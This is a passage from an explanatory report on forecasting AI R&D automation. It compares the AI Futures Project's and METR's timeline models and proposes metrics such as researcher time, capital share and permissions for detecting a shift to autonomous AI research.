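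Kokotajlo also tried extrapolating the revenue of AI companies and the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave him about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, and each requires guessing what value corresponds to Automated Coder.

Changes to a forecasting model can matter as much as new data. In late 2025, a revision moved the AI Futures Project's forecast of full coding automation later by three to five years, mainly because the forecasters had improved their model of research automation. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

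### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the project's 33 parameters to 8. It does not separate taste from coding. Research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a share f, and people work only on the rest:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β again represents ideas becoming harder to find. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

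Present uplift sets the starting point on that curve. AI is never the bottleneck in this model, so uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f). Kwa assumes uplift was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026, which would mean AI could do 25% to 50% of tasks.

The steepness of the curve is a separate input. Kwa assumes that effective compute has to grow somewhere between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. His starting growth rates are 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, or 13-fold together. If that pace simply continued, 99% automation would take this long:

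| Uplift in January 2026 | Steep curve (4.5-fold) | Middling curve (20-fold) | Shallow curve (67-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.33 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 9.3 years |

Lowering the starting uplift from 2 to 1.33 lengthens the wait by about a quarter, while switching from the steepest curve to the shallowest nearly triples it. The full simulations, in which growth rates change over time, have a median date of 2032. In these simulations too, β and the steepness of the curve matter most, and the other inputs have modest effects.

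A single uplift study therefore measures one of the less important inputs. Repeating the study as models improve would be more useful, because the change between models shows how steep the curve is. METR also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now assign to newer ones.

Even at 99% automation, this model describes assisted research, because people still do the last 1% and limit the pace. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding approaches an upper limit of 105%, so AI can do every coding task once it is capable enough. Kwa chose his version to be cautious, and calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The two curves are similar far below full automation, so today's data can't show which is right.

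Kwa also wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for the test to be informative. He still thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

### Signs of a shift to autonomous research

Direct evidence of how much people still contribute would reduce the need for such models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that AI companies could track. These six bear most directly on the change from assisted to autonomous research:

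| Metric | Change that would suggest more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less coding and analysis, more directing and reviewing AI | New company priorities |
| Capital share of research spending | Compute costs grow relative to salaries | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste |
| Distribution of compute | More goes to agents inside the company, relative to customers | Efficiency gains, changes in demand |
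| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same research | Funding, the job market |
| High-stakes decisions | Staff adopt AI's recommendations with little change | Staff misjudge or understate AI's role |
| Permissions | AI may start large training runs without approval | Official rules differ from practice |

Records of how researchers spend their time can distinguish cases that have the same result in an uplift study. Suppose two researchers each have an uplift of 4, but one spends 30 hours a week correcting the AI's work, while the other spends two hours setting its goals and leaves the rest to the AI. The second AI is much closer to working without people. Software could record researchers' time automatically, although it would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and employees might object to it.

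The capital share shows whether a company is replacing salaries with computing power, but not how it uses that computing power. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on experiments, a capital share of 67%. Spending another $1 billion on AI agents raises the share to 75%, and so does spending it on larger experiments. Distinguishing the two requires a breakdown of compute by use, which would also help supply the spending share that Cunningham and colleagues need for their threshold.

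The number of researchers a company employs could be a misleading sign of how close it is to automating research, and could remain so for a long time. Until automation is complete, AI can make people more valuable at the tasks it can't do, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring, and its headcount would probably fall only late in the process.

Tracking decisions and permissions captures contributions that take too little time to show up in an uplift study, such as choosing which of three training runs to launch. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, for each such decision by staff, whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation. Lists of permissions are easier to collect, but they still show a person who approves everything without reading it as a safeguard.

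Anthropic already publishes something close to a direct measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. In Kwa's model, AI could already do 25% to 50% of tasks in January, so the two shares must measure different things. AI can take over much of the labour in a project while people still guide every step, which would raise Kwa's share and leave Anthropic's near zero.

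The rise is also far steeper than Kwa's steepest curve, which would have taken about two years to go from 1% to 26% with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. Anthropic's figure did so in five months. Once AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised, autonomous work may spread much faster than assistance did. Or staff may have started to supervise less closely, which would raise the figure without any change in what AI can do. Comparing defect rates before and after the rise would help distinguish these explanations.

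Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and they can change very little at the most important moment. If setting the direction of research is the last task people still do, it may take up 1% of their former working time and an even smaller share of the budget. Automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the figures for time and spending.
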